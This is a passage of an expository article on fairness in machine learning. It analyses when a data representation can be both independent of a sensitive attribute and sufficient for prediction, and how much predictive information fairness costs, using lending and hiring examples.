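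Aigner and Cain doubt that such models explain much actual discrimination. The pay gaps they had in mind, perhaps 10 to 30% between workers with equal schooling, seemed too large to be a reward for risk. They argue that large firms can absorb the risk of misjudging individual workers, and that a large penalty would create a demand for tests that measure both groups equally well. They question the size of the effect in labour markets but don't dispute the arithmetic of the scores.

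*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys later models in which unequal noise can do more damage. In a model by Cornell and Welch, candidates outnumber jobs, and the jobs go to those with the highest predicted productivity. Because predictions for the better-measured group are more spread out, that group has more people at the very top. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that this group fills every position approaches one. In a model by Lundberg and Startz, people decide how much to invest in their skills before they take the test. Employers reward that investment only as far as the test detects it, so people in the badly measured group invest less and eventually become less productive on average, and the label is then no longer independent of the sensitive attribute.

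### When does no employer treat the groups differently?

The case in which two groups have equal skills but are measured unequally also leads to a general result, which is close to the definition of a fair representation. *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) examines when two essentially identical populations can receive different pay for purely informational reasons. In *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness*, Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022) reinterpret the 2018 paper's main theorem using a result that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s.

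In their model, an employer has several tasks, assigns each worker to the one where the worker's expected output is highest, and pays a wage equal to that expected output. The only relevant feature of a population is the distribution of beliefs that employers form about its members. For a yes/no skill, this is the distribution of η(X) within the group, given that employers know each worker's group.

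Suppose the scores in the credit check example predict skill, with Y = 1 meaning "skilled". An employer has an easy task, which produces nothing of value whoever does it, and a hard task, which earns 1 if the worker is skilled and loses 1 if not. In group 0, the half with a score of 1 do the hard task and earn 1 each, so the average pay is 0.5. In group 1, the half with a score of 0.7 do the hard task and earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 each, so the average pay is 0.2. An employer with only the hard task would pay both groups an average of zero. This is the situation in Aigner and Cain's basic model, where pay is the predicted skill.

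For two populations with the same distribution of skills, Escudé and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- If the distributions of beliefs are identical, every employer pays both groups the same on average.
- If one distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the other, meaning that it has the same mean but is more spread out, no employer pays the less spread-out group more on average, and some employers pay it less.
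- If the distributions differ and neither is a spread of the other, some employers favour one group and some favour the other.

The scores 0 and 1 are a mean-preserving spread of 0.3 and 0.7, so group 1 can only lose. Escudé and colleagues consider some form of discrimination inevitable whenever the two distributions differ. Employers as a whole treat two equally skilled groups alike exactly when the scores have the same distribution in both, which parallels the guarantee that a fair representation gives against every possible vendor.

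### The missing step in Zhou and colleagues' theorem

Both the bureau example and the credit check example refute the first line of the proof by Zhou and colleagues, the step from Y ⊥ A to the existence of a fair and sufficient representation. Their method trains a representation to minimise

L(R) = −α · D(R, Y) + (1 − α) · D(R, A) + λ · (distance of R from a standard normal distribution).

Here D measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. The weight α (0 < α ≤ 1) balances sufficiency against fairness. The theorem covers only representations with a standard normal distribution, so the last term is zero.

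According to the theorem, if Y ⊥ A, then any fair and sufficient representation R₀ minimises L for every α. Read literally, this applies only if such an R₀ exists, and once that is assumed, the proof does not use Y ⊥ A again.

A file with one or two bits can't produce a normally distributed summary, so the examples arguably fall outside the theorem. We can easily fix this by adding an irrelevant entry to each file, a random number drawn from a normal distribution. This makes normally distributed summaries possible and leaves all the scores the same.

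The rest of the proof compares R₀ with any other R:

L(R₀) − L(R) = α · [D(R, Y) − D(R₀, Y)] − (1 − α) · D(R, A) ≤ 0.

The bracket is at most zero if no representation depends on Y more strongly than a sufficient one does. The last term can't raise the total, because D is never negative. So if a fair and sufficient representation with the required distribution exists, it minimises the objective for every α.

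Even this conditional claim depends on the choice of D. Zhou and colleagues require that D is zero only for independent variables, that processing X never increases its dependence on Y, and that processing leaves the dependence unchanged exactly when the result is sufficient. Mutual information has all three properties. Distance covariance, which they use in practice, lacks the second property because doubling every value of R doubles it.

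Requiring a standard normal distribution fixes the scale but doesn't fully solve this problem. A summary could divide the bell curve into very thin slices and assign them alternately to repayers and defaulters. If the label is noiseless, this summary determines the outcome perfectly, yet its distance covariance with the outcome is close to zero because the two sets of slices span almost the same range. A summary that puts all repayers on the right and all defaulters on the left is no more informative, but it scores far better on the objective.

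The picture of two separate circles goes wrong because it leaves out the file. Information about Y and information about A can be unrelated to each other while a single entry carries both. In the bureau example with both probabilities equal to one half, Y and A play interchangeable parts in min(Y, A). Any summary R of the file therefore depends on A exactly as strongly as it depends on Y, and the objective reduces to

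L(R) = (1 − 2α) · D(R, Y).

If α is below one half, the minimum is a summary that contains nothing about either variable, and if α is above one half, it is a summary that depends on both as much as possible. At exactly one half, all summaries are equally good. But in Zhou and colleagues' simulations with an independent label, accuracy and fairness barely changed as they varied α from 0.1 to 1. The simulations had separate features for the outcome and the attribute, so the representation that their proof assumes did exist.

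## What is the exact condition, and which other fairness criteria follow from it?

In every failed example so far, the optimal score η(X) had different distributions in the two groups. This is the only possible obstacle. A representation of X that is both fair and sufficient exists if and only if

η(X) ⊥ A,

which means that the optimal score has the same distribution in every group. The three assumptions that made an independent label enough are three ways of securing this condition. If the features determine the outcome, η(X) equals Y. If the features come in separate blocks, η(X) depends only on the block that is unrelated to A. If the whole file is independent of A, so is everything calculated from it.

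### The proof

One direction is already familiar: a sufficient R determines η(X), so if R is independent of A, η(X) is too.

Conversely, suppose η(X) ⊥ A, and let R = η(X). Then R is fair by assumption, and it is sufficient because the optimal score η(X) always is.

Random noise doesn't change the result. Let R = r(X, N), where N is noise independent of X, Y and A together, which is how Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, defines randomised predictors. For someone who already has the file, R adds nothing but noise, so

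P(Y = 1 | X, R) = P(Y = 1 | X) = η(X).

If R is sufficient, the left-hand side also equals P(Y = 1 | R). So η(X) is again a function of R, and the rest of the proof is the same. The noise must be independent of all three variables. If the lender tossed a different coin for each group, the group would in effect be an extra entry in the file, and the condition would apply to the larger file.

The proof needs only the fact that η(X) is the smallest sufficient summary. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, uses the same fact in a different debate, about treating similar people similarly. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) contains a theorem closely related to the whole criterion, on how much demographic parity increases prediction error. The increase depends on how far apart the groups' distributions of the best possible prediction are.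 If those distributions have densities, the theorem gives the increase exactly, and it is zero only when all the distributions coincide.

A similar criterion holds for users who need less than the full probabilities. Sevetlidis proves that if the best decision under a given loss is unique, a representation supports it exactly when that decision is a function of the representation. By the argument above, a fair representation that supports the best decision exists if and only if that decision is independent of A. For squared error on a yes/no outcome, the best decision is to report η(X), so the condition is the same as before. If only the number of mistakes matters, the best decision depends only on whether η(X) is above one half, so only this needs to be independent of A, which is a weaker requirement. In the credit check example, η(X) is above one half for half of each group, so the reading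 M is a fair summary that supports the best guesses, even though no fair summary supports the best probabilities.

### Label independence is neither necessary nor enough

Whether Y ⊥ A and whether η(X) ⊥ A are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur:

| | η(X) ⊥ A, so a fair and sufficient R exists | η(X) depends on A, so none exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Y ⊥ A** | X determines Y; R = Y works | X = min(Y, A), the credit bureau's record |
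| **Y depends on A** | X ⊥ A and Y = min(X, A); R = X works | X = Y |

In the bottom right cell, the file reveals the outcome, and the outcome is more common in one group, which creates the familiar conflict. The bottom left cell is more surprising. Suppose the file records only whether an applicant has a steady job, and half of each group has one. After the loans go out, employers dismiss all their workers from group 0, so only people from group 1 who had a steady job repay. The base rates are 50% in group 1 and 0% in group 0, so the outcome is far from independent of group. But the score is 1/2 for every applicant with a steady job and 0 for everyone else, and steady jobs are equally common in both groups. R = X is therefore fair, and it is sufficient because it is the whole file.

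The formula for the gap in mean scores gives the same answer. Among people with jobs, Y equals A, so the covariance of Y and A is the variance of A, which is 1/4 if the groups are equal in size. Among people without jobs, the covariance is 0. The average covariance is 1/8, and dividing it by 1/4 gives 1/2. The base-rate gap is also 1/2, so subtracting gives a gap in mean scores of zero.

The bottom left cell is a counterexample to Zhou and colleagues' claim that no representation can be both sufficient and fair when Y depends on A.

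This cell is also consistent with a theorem by Matsui Smola and Smola, who prove that fair features carry no predictive signal when base rates differ. Their definition of fair features requires more than R ⊥ A. Within each outcome, the features must also have the same distribution in both groups, as equalised odds requires. The job record is independent of the group and clearly helps to predict repayment, but it doesn't meet this second condition, because half of the defaulters in group 0 had a steady job and none of those in group 1 did.

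The result in this cell isn't very fair in any everyday sense. Two applicants with steady jobs get the same score of 1/2, although the one from group 1 will certainly repay and the one from group 0 certainly won't. The representation keeps all the information in the file about repayment, but the file omits the applicant's group, which determines whether these two repay.

### When the file contains all that the group says about the outcome

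Label independence becomes necessary if the file leaves out nothing of this kind. The precise assumption is Y ⊥ A given X: among people with identical files, both groups repay at the same rate. In that case, P(Y = 1 | X, A) = η(X), and averaging over the files in group a gives

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = E[η(X) | A = a].

If a fair and sufficient representation exists, then η(X) ⊥ A, so the right-hand side is the same for every group. The left-hand side is the group's base rate, so all groups have the same base rate. With more than two outcomes, the same argument applies to each one.

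The assumption holds if the file includes the group or reveals it exactly, because people with identical files then belong to the same group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, build the assumption into their model and argue that this loses no generality, because one can always consider cases in which the two groups never share a file. The assumption may also hold approximately for a long file that omits the group. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that many features together may predict the group so well that adding the group would not change the forecast.

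It also rescues Zhou and colleagues' claim about dependent labels in the linear example that they use to illustrate it. There, X consists of independent normal variables, and

Y = f(PᵀX) + noise, A = g(QᵀX) + noise.

The columns of P are the directions in feature space that matter for the outcome, and the columns of Q are those that matter for the attribute. If the two noise terms are independent of each other and of X, then Y ⊥ A given X, and no representation can be both fair and sufficient if Y depends on A. Zhou and colleagues remove from P everything that lies along Q. If the two sets of directions are at right angles, there is nothing to remove, and PᵀX is both fair and sufficient. Otherwise, the projection generally loses some information about Y.

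Even with this assumption, an independent label is still not enough, as the credit check example with the file (M, A) showed.

When the label is noiseless, η(X) ⊥ A and Y ⊥ A are the same condition, and Zhou and colleagues are right whether or not the label depends on A.

### The answer depends on which features the file contains

Because η(X) depends on X, changing the file can change the answer. The credit check again has equal groups, half of each repays, and the check is wrong 30% of the time in group 1 only. Within each group, the two scores in the table are equally common:

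| Contents of the file | Scores in group 0 | Scores in group 1 | Is η(X) ⊥ A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| M | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.15 | Yes |
| M and A | 1, 0 | 0.7, 0.3 | No |
| M, A and a second check that is always right | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes |

The condition fails when the group is added to M, but holds again once a second, better check is added. A lender can therefore fix a failure either by collecting more data or by discarding some. Collecting more is better for the lender here, because the file with the second check predicts every repayment correctly, while predictions from M alone are wrong for 15% of applicants.

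The "yes" for M alone also holds only when half of the applicants repay, because otherwise the check's errors don't cancel out. Baer and colleagues call a model "unfaithful" if two variables are independent even though the causal graph connects them, and they consider exact cancellation unusual unless someone constructs the variables to produce it.

If a file identifies each person uniquely, say by their fingerprints, it determines everyone's outcome within a fixed population, so the condition reduces to equal base rates. This doesn't help with new applicants, whose outcomes nobody has seen. At the other extreme, an empty file meets the condition trivially. Räz finds that individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions, also depends on how well the features distinguish people. If each person has a unique identifier and any two different people count as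 maximally dissimilar, every predictor passes. If everyone has the same features, only a constant predictor passes.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the choice of features can change which of two people has the higher predicted value. A claim that a representation is fair and sufficient is therefore incomplete unless it lists the features for which the representation is sufficient.

### Equalised odds and calibration within groups

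Suppose that R is fair and sufficient and that Y ⊥ A given X. Then R satisfies the other two main criteria as well. For a representation that may include noise,

P(Y = 1 | X, R, A) = P(Y = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | R).

The first equality holds because R adds only noise to the file, the second by the assumption about A, and the third by sufficiency. Averaging over the files of people who share the same R and the same group gives P(Y = 1 | R, A) = P(Y = 1 | R), so Y ⊥ A given R. This is calibration within groups, so statistical sufficiency implies the fairness literature's "sufficiency" whenever the group adds no information about Y beyond what is in the file. The argument doesn't use R ⊥ A, so it also applies to unfair representations.

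Fairness then gives

P(R = r, Y = y | A = a) = P(Y = y | R = r, A = a) · P(R = r | A = a)
= P(Y = y | R = r) · P(R = r)
= P(R = r, Y = y).

So the pair (R, Y) is independent of A. For any prediction Ŷ made from R alone, (Ŷ, Y) is also independent of A. Ŷ therefore satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration within groups all at once. It also satisfies every other criterion in Mitchell and colleagues' catalogue that compares groups using only predictions and outcomes, such as equal accuracy or an equal share of repayers among the people approved.

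The optimal score η(X) is also calibrated in the stricter sense, since its probabilities are correct in each group. Other predictions from R may need relabelling first. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that any score with Y ⊥ A given the score can be calibrated in every group this way.

Without the assumption about A, equalised odds and calibration can both fail. Take the file that contains only M, for which R = M is fair and sufficient, and a lender who approves everyone with M = 1:

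| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 50% | 50% |
| Repayers who are approved | 100% | 70% |
| Defaulters who are approved | 0% | 30% |
| Approved people who repay | 100% | 70% |

The lender approves the same share of each group but rejects 30% of the applicants in group 1 who would repay and none of those in group 0. Adding the group back to the file restores calibration. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that the probability of the outcome given the group and any summary of the features is a score calibrated within groups. But here that score also reveals the group, so it violates demographic parity. Neither file gives the lender all three criteria without a loss of information.

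It is no accident that M fails both criteria together. Xu measures a violation of equalised odds by the conditional mutual information between the prediction and the attribute given the outcome. For a representation, this is I(A; R | Y), and the corresponding measure for calibration is I(A; Y | R). Expanding I(A; R, Y) by the chain rule in two ways gives

I(A; R) + I(A; Y | R) = I(A; Y) + I(A; R | Y).

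If R is fair and the label is independent, the first term on each side is zero, so the two violations are equal. A fair representation of data with an independent label therefore satisfies both criteria or neither. M violates both, each by about 0.17 bits.

Mitchell and colleagues report a converse. If a score satisfies both equalised odds and calibration within groups, then the score and the outcome are jointly independent of the attribute, unless some combination of values never occurs, as when a score predicts perfectly.

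### The exception for equal base rates

These criteria became famous for being incompatible. Mitchell and colleagues recount the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had misclassified Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that among defendants rated higher risk, about the same share of each group was rearrested.

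Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the two sides were asking for things that rarely go together. In terms of lending, they impose three conditions on a score: it is calibrated in each group in the strict sense, repayers have the same average score in both groups, and so do defaulters. The conditions on averages are a weaker form of equalised odds. Let p be a group's repayment rate, x the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. Calibration makes the average score in the group equal to p, so

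(1 − p) · x + p · y = p.

This equation gives one line for each group, and the point (x, y) must lie on both. If the groups have different repayment rates, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the rates are equal, the lines coincide and the equation allows any point along them.

The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola extend the conflict to every pair among demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration within groups. When base rates differ, no score can satisfy both parity and calibration, and only a useless or perfect score can satisfy either of the other two pairs.

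When base rates are equal, Kleinberg and colleagues show that the three conditions are compatible by giving everyone the same uninformative score, the common base rate. This does not establish whether an informative score can also satisfy all three, a question they take up in the last technical section of their paper.

They start with the score that gives each file its own repayment rate, which is η(X). It has a smaller expected error than any other calibrated score, so unless it happens to meet the conditions, meeting them costs accuracy. When does it meet them? Among people with a score of η, a share η repays, so an average over repayers weights each score by itself. With a common base rate p, the average score of repayers in group a is

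E[η(X)² | A = a] / p = p + Var(η(X) | A = a) / p.

The optimal score therefore meets all three conditions exactly when its variance is the same in both groups. The condition η(X) ⊥ A guarantees this but is stricter, because it requires the whole distribution to match.

In the credit check example with the file (M, A), the variances are 0.25 and 0.04. Repayers have an average score of 1 in group 0 and 0.58 in group 1, so η(X) fails. But the lender can still find an informative score that passes. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such a score exists if and only if there are two informative calibrated scores, one whose average for repayers is at least as high in group 1 as in group 0, and one whose average for repayers is at least as high in group 0 as in group 1. They prove this by mixing the two scores at random in the right proportion.

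Here η(X) favours group 0. A second score favours group 1 by keeping that group's scores of 0.7 and 0.3 and giving everyone in group 0 a score of 0.5. The lender uses η(X) with probability 0.16 and the second score with probability 0.84. In group 0, repayers then have an average score of 0.16 · 1 + 0.84 · 0.5 = 0.58, and defaulters have an average score of 0.84 · 0.5 = 0.42. Group 1 has the same two averages, so all three conditions hold.

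This score still reveals everyone's group, because people in group 0 score 1, 0.5 or 0 and people in group 1 score 0.7 or 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender would approve 8% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. More generally, Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem shows that a score or model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another whenever the two groups' data differ, even if base rates are equal. In the example, the lender has also discarded most of the information the accurate check provides about group 0.

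The mixture relies on giving different scores to people with identical files. If the lender must treat identical files alike, the average calibrated score of repayers can only be 1 or 0.5 in group 0, and 0.58 or 0.5 in group 1. These averages match only at 0.5, where everyone has the same score. For files in general, Kleinberg and colleagues show that deciding whether an informative score exists under this restriction is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof encodes subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. They left open whether the version with random mixing can be solved efficiently.

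Finding a fair score is hard when a lender is willing to lose information, because there are many scores to choose from. If the score must also be sufficient and the probabilities are known, the lender can skip the search and just compare the distributions of η(X) in the two groups. If they differ, no representation is both fair and sufficient.

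## How much predictive information is lost when the condition fails?

If the optimal score η(X) has different distributions in the two groups, any fair summary loses some of the file's information about repayment. The lender may lose very little of that information or all of it.

The credit bureau example, with X = min(Y, A), is the extreme case. Without the file, the uncertainty about repayment is 1 bit. With it, the uncertainty is 0 for the quarter of applicants with X = 1 and 0.918 bits for each of the others, an average of 0.689 bits. The file therefore carries 0.311 bits about repayment, and a lender who uses it predicts correctly for 75% of applicants. Every fair summary of the file is independent of it, so fairness reduces the information from 0.311 bits to 0 and the accuracy from 75% to 50%.

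### When is the loss total?

Privacy researchers have studied almost the same problem under the name perfect privacy. They ask what someone can disclose about data while revealing nothing about a private variable. Calmon, Makhdoumi Kakhaki and Medard (2015) answer this for data with finitely many values in *Fundamental limits of perfect privacy*. They use principal inertia components, which measure how strongly functions of the data correlate with functions of the private variable. In lending terms, a fair summary that is more than pure noise exists exactly when some non-constant score f(X) has the same average in every group.

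To see why, suppose the lender has such a score. For each applicant it tosses a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε · f(x), where ε is small enough to keep this between 0 and 1, and records only the result. Heads are equally common in every group because f has the same average in each, so the record is fair. Heads are also more common for files with a high f, so the record contains some information about the file. Conversely, suppose R is fair but not independent of X. Then for some value r, the probability P(R = r | X = x) varies with x and has the same average in every group, so it is a score of the required kind.

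*On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) states the condition in terms of a matrix. The matrix has a column for each possible file x, containing the probability P(A = a | X = x) for each group a. An informative fair summary exists if and only if the columns are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero. In the bureau example, the columns are (1, 0) for X = 1 and (1/3, 2/3) for X = 0. Neither is a multiple of the other, so they are linearly independent and the lender can keep no information from the file.

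With two groups, each column has only two entries, so any three columns are linearly dependent. A file with three or more possible values therefore always has a fair summary that keeps some information. Real files have far more possible values than three, but the information kept may be unrelated to repayment. *On Perfect Privacy*, a later version of Rassouli and Gündüz's paper, gives the further condition needed to keep information about repayment. There must be weights for which the weighted columns for A sum to zero but the corresponding weighted columns for Y do not. In other words, some score must have the same average in every group and be correlated with the outcome.

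For two groups and a yes/no outcome, it follows that a fair summary can contain nothing about repayment exactly when

η(x) = c + d · P(A = 1 | X = x)

for some constants c and d. A score has the same average in both groups exactly when it is uncorrelated with P(A = 1 | X). If η(X) has the form above, any such score is uncorrelated with η(X) too, and so with repayment. If η(X) does not have this form, the lender can subtract from it the best straight-line prediction based on P(A = 1 | X), and the remainder is a score that meets both requirements.

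If a file has only two possible values, and one is stronger evidence of membership in group 1 than the other, the equation always holds, because a straight line passes through any two points. For a long file, the equation would hold only by a remarkable coincidence, so total loss is mainly a danger when the lender has very little information.

An attribute with many values is harder to hide. Rassouli and Gündüz consider two correlated, jointly normal variables, as a person's savings and age might roughly be. They prove that any summary of savings alone that is independent of age is also independent of savings.

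### Partial loss, measured in bits

When the loss is only partial and the file has finitely many values, the lender can calculate the loss exactly. Each value of a fair summary stands for a mixture of files in which the groups appear in their overall proportions. The permitted mixtures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Since combining mixtures never reduces uncertainty on average, the best summary uses only the mixtures at the corners. Rassouli and Gündüz show that choosing how often to use each corner is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

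The paper's worked example has two groups and four possible files, and the aim is to keep as much information about the file as possible. The file contains 1.75 bits, of which knowing the group would supply only 0.128. The best fair summary keeps 0.915 bits and so loses 0.835. (The printed value is 0.906, but the example's own weights give 0.915.) As in the noiseless case, hiding the group can remove far more information than the file contains about the group.

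The same method works for repayment. In the credit check example, the file is (M, A), where M is always right in group 0 and wrong 30% of the time in group 1. The groups are equal in size, so each corner combines one kind of file from group 0 with one kind from group 1, in equal parts. The best solution pairs files with the same value of M, which means keeping M and dropping A. The full file carries 0.559 bits about repayment and M carries 0.390, so the fair representation loses 0.169 bits, or about 30% of the information.

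### A bound from covariances

A simpler calculation needs only variances and covariances. The noiseless bound of Zhao and colleagues depends on the correlation between Y and A, which is zero in the bureau example, so it would imply no loss there. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) gives a lower bound on the error that depends on the difference between the groups' average outcomes, which is also zero when Y is independent of A.

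Zhao and colleagues' theorem for noisy outcomes replaces Y and A with what the file predicts about them. Let a(X) = E[A | X], which for a yes/no attribute is the probability that someone with file X belongs to group 1. If R does not help to predict the average of A, then

Var(E[Y | R]) ≤ Var(η(X)) − Cov(η(X), a(X))² / Var(a(X)).

The left-hand side is the variance in repayment that R explains. The first term on the right is the variance that the whole file explains, and the second is the minimum loss in explained variance from requiring R to be fair.

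Zhao and colleagues prove this by solving a relaxed optimisation problem, but there is also a short direct proof. Split the optimal score into

η(X) = constant + β · a(X) + e, with β = Cov(η(X), a(X)) / Var(a(X)),

so that the remainder e is uncorrelated with a(X). Since R comes from the file alone, apart from noise, E[Y | R] is the average of η(X) among people who share the same R. The average of a(X) among those people is E[A | R], which fairness makes constant. All the variation in E[Y | R] therefore comes from e, and it can't exceed Var(e), which is the right-hand side of the bound.

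In the bureau example, Y and A play interchangeable parts, so η(X) = a(X). Both variances and the covariance equal 1/12, and the bound is

1/12 − (1/12)² / (1/12) = 0,

which is correct, since every fair summary is useless. The covariance between Y and A is zero, but the covariance between their predictions is not.

Zhao and colleagues show that their bound can be reached when the features follow a normal distribution. For other data, the bound can be higher than any fair summary achieves. In the credit check example with the file (M, A), a(X) is A. The mean scores in the two groups are equal, so the covariance is zero, and the bound allows a fair summary to explain all of the score's variance of 0.145. The best fair summary, M, explains only 0.1225. The bound is too high because it depends on averages and doesn't account for the scores being more spread out in one group.

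### The exact cost in squared error

To take the spread into account, one has to compare the whole distributions. Suppose the file includes the group, and the lender makes a prediction g. Its expected squared error has two parts:

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − η(X))²] + E[(η(X) − g)²].

The first part is error that nobody with this file can avoid. The second is what the lender adds by departing from the optimal score. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, prove that the smallest possible addition under demographic parity is

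min over ν of Σₐ P(A = a) · W₂²(νₐ, ν),

where νₐ is the distribution of the optimal score in group a, and ν is the single distribution that every group receives instead.

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W₂² is the smallest average squared distance the grains can move to turn one pile into the other. For scores on a line, keeping the grains in order from lowest score to highest achieves this minimum.

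The distribution ν that minimises the weighted sum is called the barycentre. When scores are single numbers, it is found by averaging the groups' scores at each rank, weighted by group size. Its median, for instance, is the weighted average of the groups' medians. The best fair prediction for a person therefore depends on their rank within their own group. In an example from Chzhen and colleagues, a job candidate's fair salary is a weighted average of their own market salary and that of the equally ranked candidate in the other group.

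In the credit check example, half of each group has the higher score and half has the lower:

| Rank within the group | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 | Barycentre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Lower half | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Every score moves by 0.15, so the cost is 0.15² = 0.0225. (The theorem assumes continuous distributions. With only a few possible scores, the lender may have to break ties at random, but here the halves match exactly.)

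Computing the errors directly gives the same figure. With the full file, the expected squared error is zero in group 0 and 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21 in group 1, an average of 0.105. The barycentre's scores equal the predictions from M alone, whose expected squared error is 0.85 · 0.15 = 0.1275. The difference is 0.1275 − 0.105 = 0.0225, so fairness raises the squared error by 21%.

For two groups, the cost simplifies to q(1 − q) · W₂²(ν₀, ν₁), where q is the share of people in group 1. If the two distributions have the same shape apart from their position and width, then

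W₂² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

When the label is independent of the group and the file includes the group, the two groups' means are equal, so only the difference in their standard deviations matters. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.2, which again gives ¼ · 0.3² = 0.0225.

The formula also applies to the normally distributed skills in Aigner and Cain's model of employers. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the test has a reliability of 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other. The standard deviations of the predictions are √0.8 and √0.4 times that of skill, so parity adds ¼ · (0.894 − 0.632)², or about 0.017 of the variance of skill, to the mean squared error. The unavoidable error already averages 0.4 of that variance, so parity increases the error by only about 4%.

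For workers with a test score of 70, the fair predictions are 63.7 in the well-measured group and 59.7 in the badly measured one, instead of 66 and 58. They still differ because a score of 70 is more exceptional in the well-measured group, where scores are less spread out because they contain less noise.

If the file omits the group, the Wasserstein formula gives only a lower limit on the increase in squared error, because the lender can't treat people with identical files differently according to their group. In the bureau example, the formula gives 0.056, but the squared error actually rises by 0.083, from 0.167 to 0.25.

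### The loss depends on the decision

Measures in bits or squared error average over many possible uses of a prediction, but a lender has a specific decision to make. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) therefore studies the trade-off between fairness and performance for arbitrary utility functions.

Suppose the lender in the credit check example earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses L on each default. Lending is profitable if the probability of repayment exceeds L / (1 + L), so the cut-off is 0.5 when L = 1 and 0.8 when L = 4. The table compares the best rule based on the full file with the best rule that approves equal shares of both groups. Profits are averages per applicant.

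| Cut-off | Loss on a default | Best rule approves, group 0 | Best rule approves, group 1 | Profit, best rule | Profit, best fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 50% | 100% | 0.438 | 0.406 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 50% | 0% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 50% | 0% | 0.250 | 0 |

At 0.5, requiring parity doesn't reduce the lender's profit, because the best rule overall already satisfies it. At 0.8, the best rule that satisfies parity is to approve everyone with M = 1. Of these applicants, 85% repay, so lending to them is still profitable, but the profit is only half that of the best rule overall. At 0.9, lending to applicants with an 85% chance of repayment would lose money, so the best rule that satisfies parity is to make no loans.

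One lender therefore loses nothing by using the summary M instead of the full file, while another gets no value from M. A builder who tests M only by counting mistakes will find no loss.

### Does it help to know the group?

The functional representation lemma seems to offer a way to avoid this loss. For any file X and attribute A, there is a variable Z that is independent of A, and therefore fair, such that X can be reconstructed exactly from Z and A together. The pair (Z, A) therefore keeps all the information in X. Zhao and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove their noiseless theorem.

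In the bureau example, Z can be the record for applicants from group 1 and a fair coin toss for applicants from group 0. Z is then 1 for half of each group, and X = min(Z, A).

But the pair (Z, A) isn't fair, since it contains the group. Anyone who has both Z and A can reconstruct the file and produce the same unequal scores as before. In the credit check example, where Z can be M, the pair is the original file. Parity is guaranteed only for predictions from Z alone.

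Knowing the group can still help if the lender uses it to build Z and then withholds it from whoever makes the predictions. The bureau example shows how much:

| | File X only | File X and group A |
|---|---|---|
| Information about repayment, no fairness constraint | 0.311 bits | 0.500 bits |
| Information about repayment, best fair summary | 0 bits | 0.189 bits |
| Accuracy, no fairness constraint | 75% | 75% |
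| Accuracy, best fair summary | 50% | 75% |
| Squared error, no fairness constraint | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Squared error, best fair summary | 0.250 | 0.1875 |

If the file includes the group, the best fair summary is Z. Among applicants with Z = 1, everyone from group 1 and half of those from group 0 repay, so 75% repay overall. The accuracy is as high as it would be without any fairness constraint. Knowing each person's age changes the calculation for savings just as much, because the lender can subtract the average savings at that age. Under the normal distribution, the remainder is independent of age. Rassouli and Gündüz show that there is then no finite limit to how much information about savings a fair summary can keep.

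Even with this kind of fairness, a lender who approves everyone with Z = 1 accepts every future repayer in group 1 but chooses at random among applicants from group 0. The file contains nothing that distinguishes the group 0 applicants from one another, so the lender can't do better with it.

A lender may also be unable to use the group, for legal reasons or because it doesn't have the data. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) studies this case. In one of its examples, the features are normally distributed in both groups, but the means differ and one group has twice the variance of the other. A weighted sum of the features then has the same distribution in both groups only if all the weights are zero. A predictor that may use the group can easily achieve parity with a separate weighted sum for each group.

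They do find non-constant fair predictions without the group, provided that the scores vary continuously. The method divides files into those more common in one group, those more common in the other and those equally common in both. Files equally common in both keep their optimal scores. For each of the other two categories, the method uses only the surplus, the amount by which one group outnumbers the other at each file. It ranks the files by optimal score within each surplus and gives equal ranks the same prediction. Parity then holds because the groups differ only in their surpluses, and both surpluses produce the same predictions. In the bureau example, each surplus consists of a single file, so there is nothing to rank and the prediction is constant.

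Chzhen and Schreuder advise against using their own method in practice. In effect, it estimates each person's group from their record, so people whose records resemble those of the other group get a prediction meant for that group. They argue that letting the predictor use the sensitive attribute can avoid this problem.

### Limits set by the labels and limits set by the data

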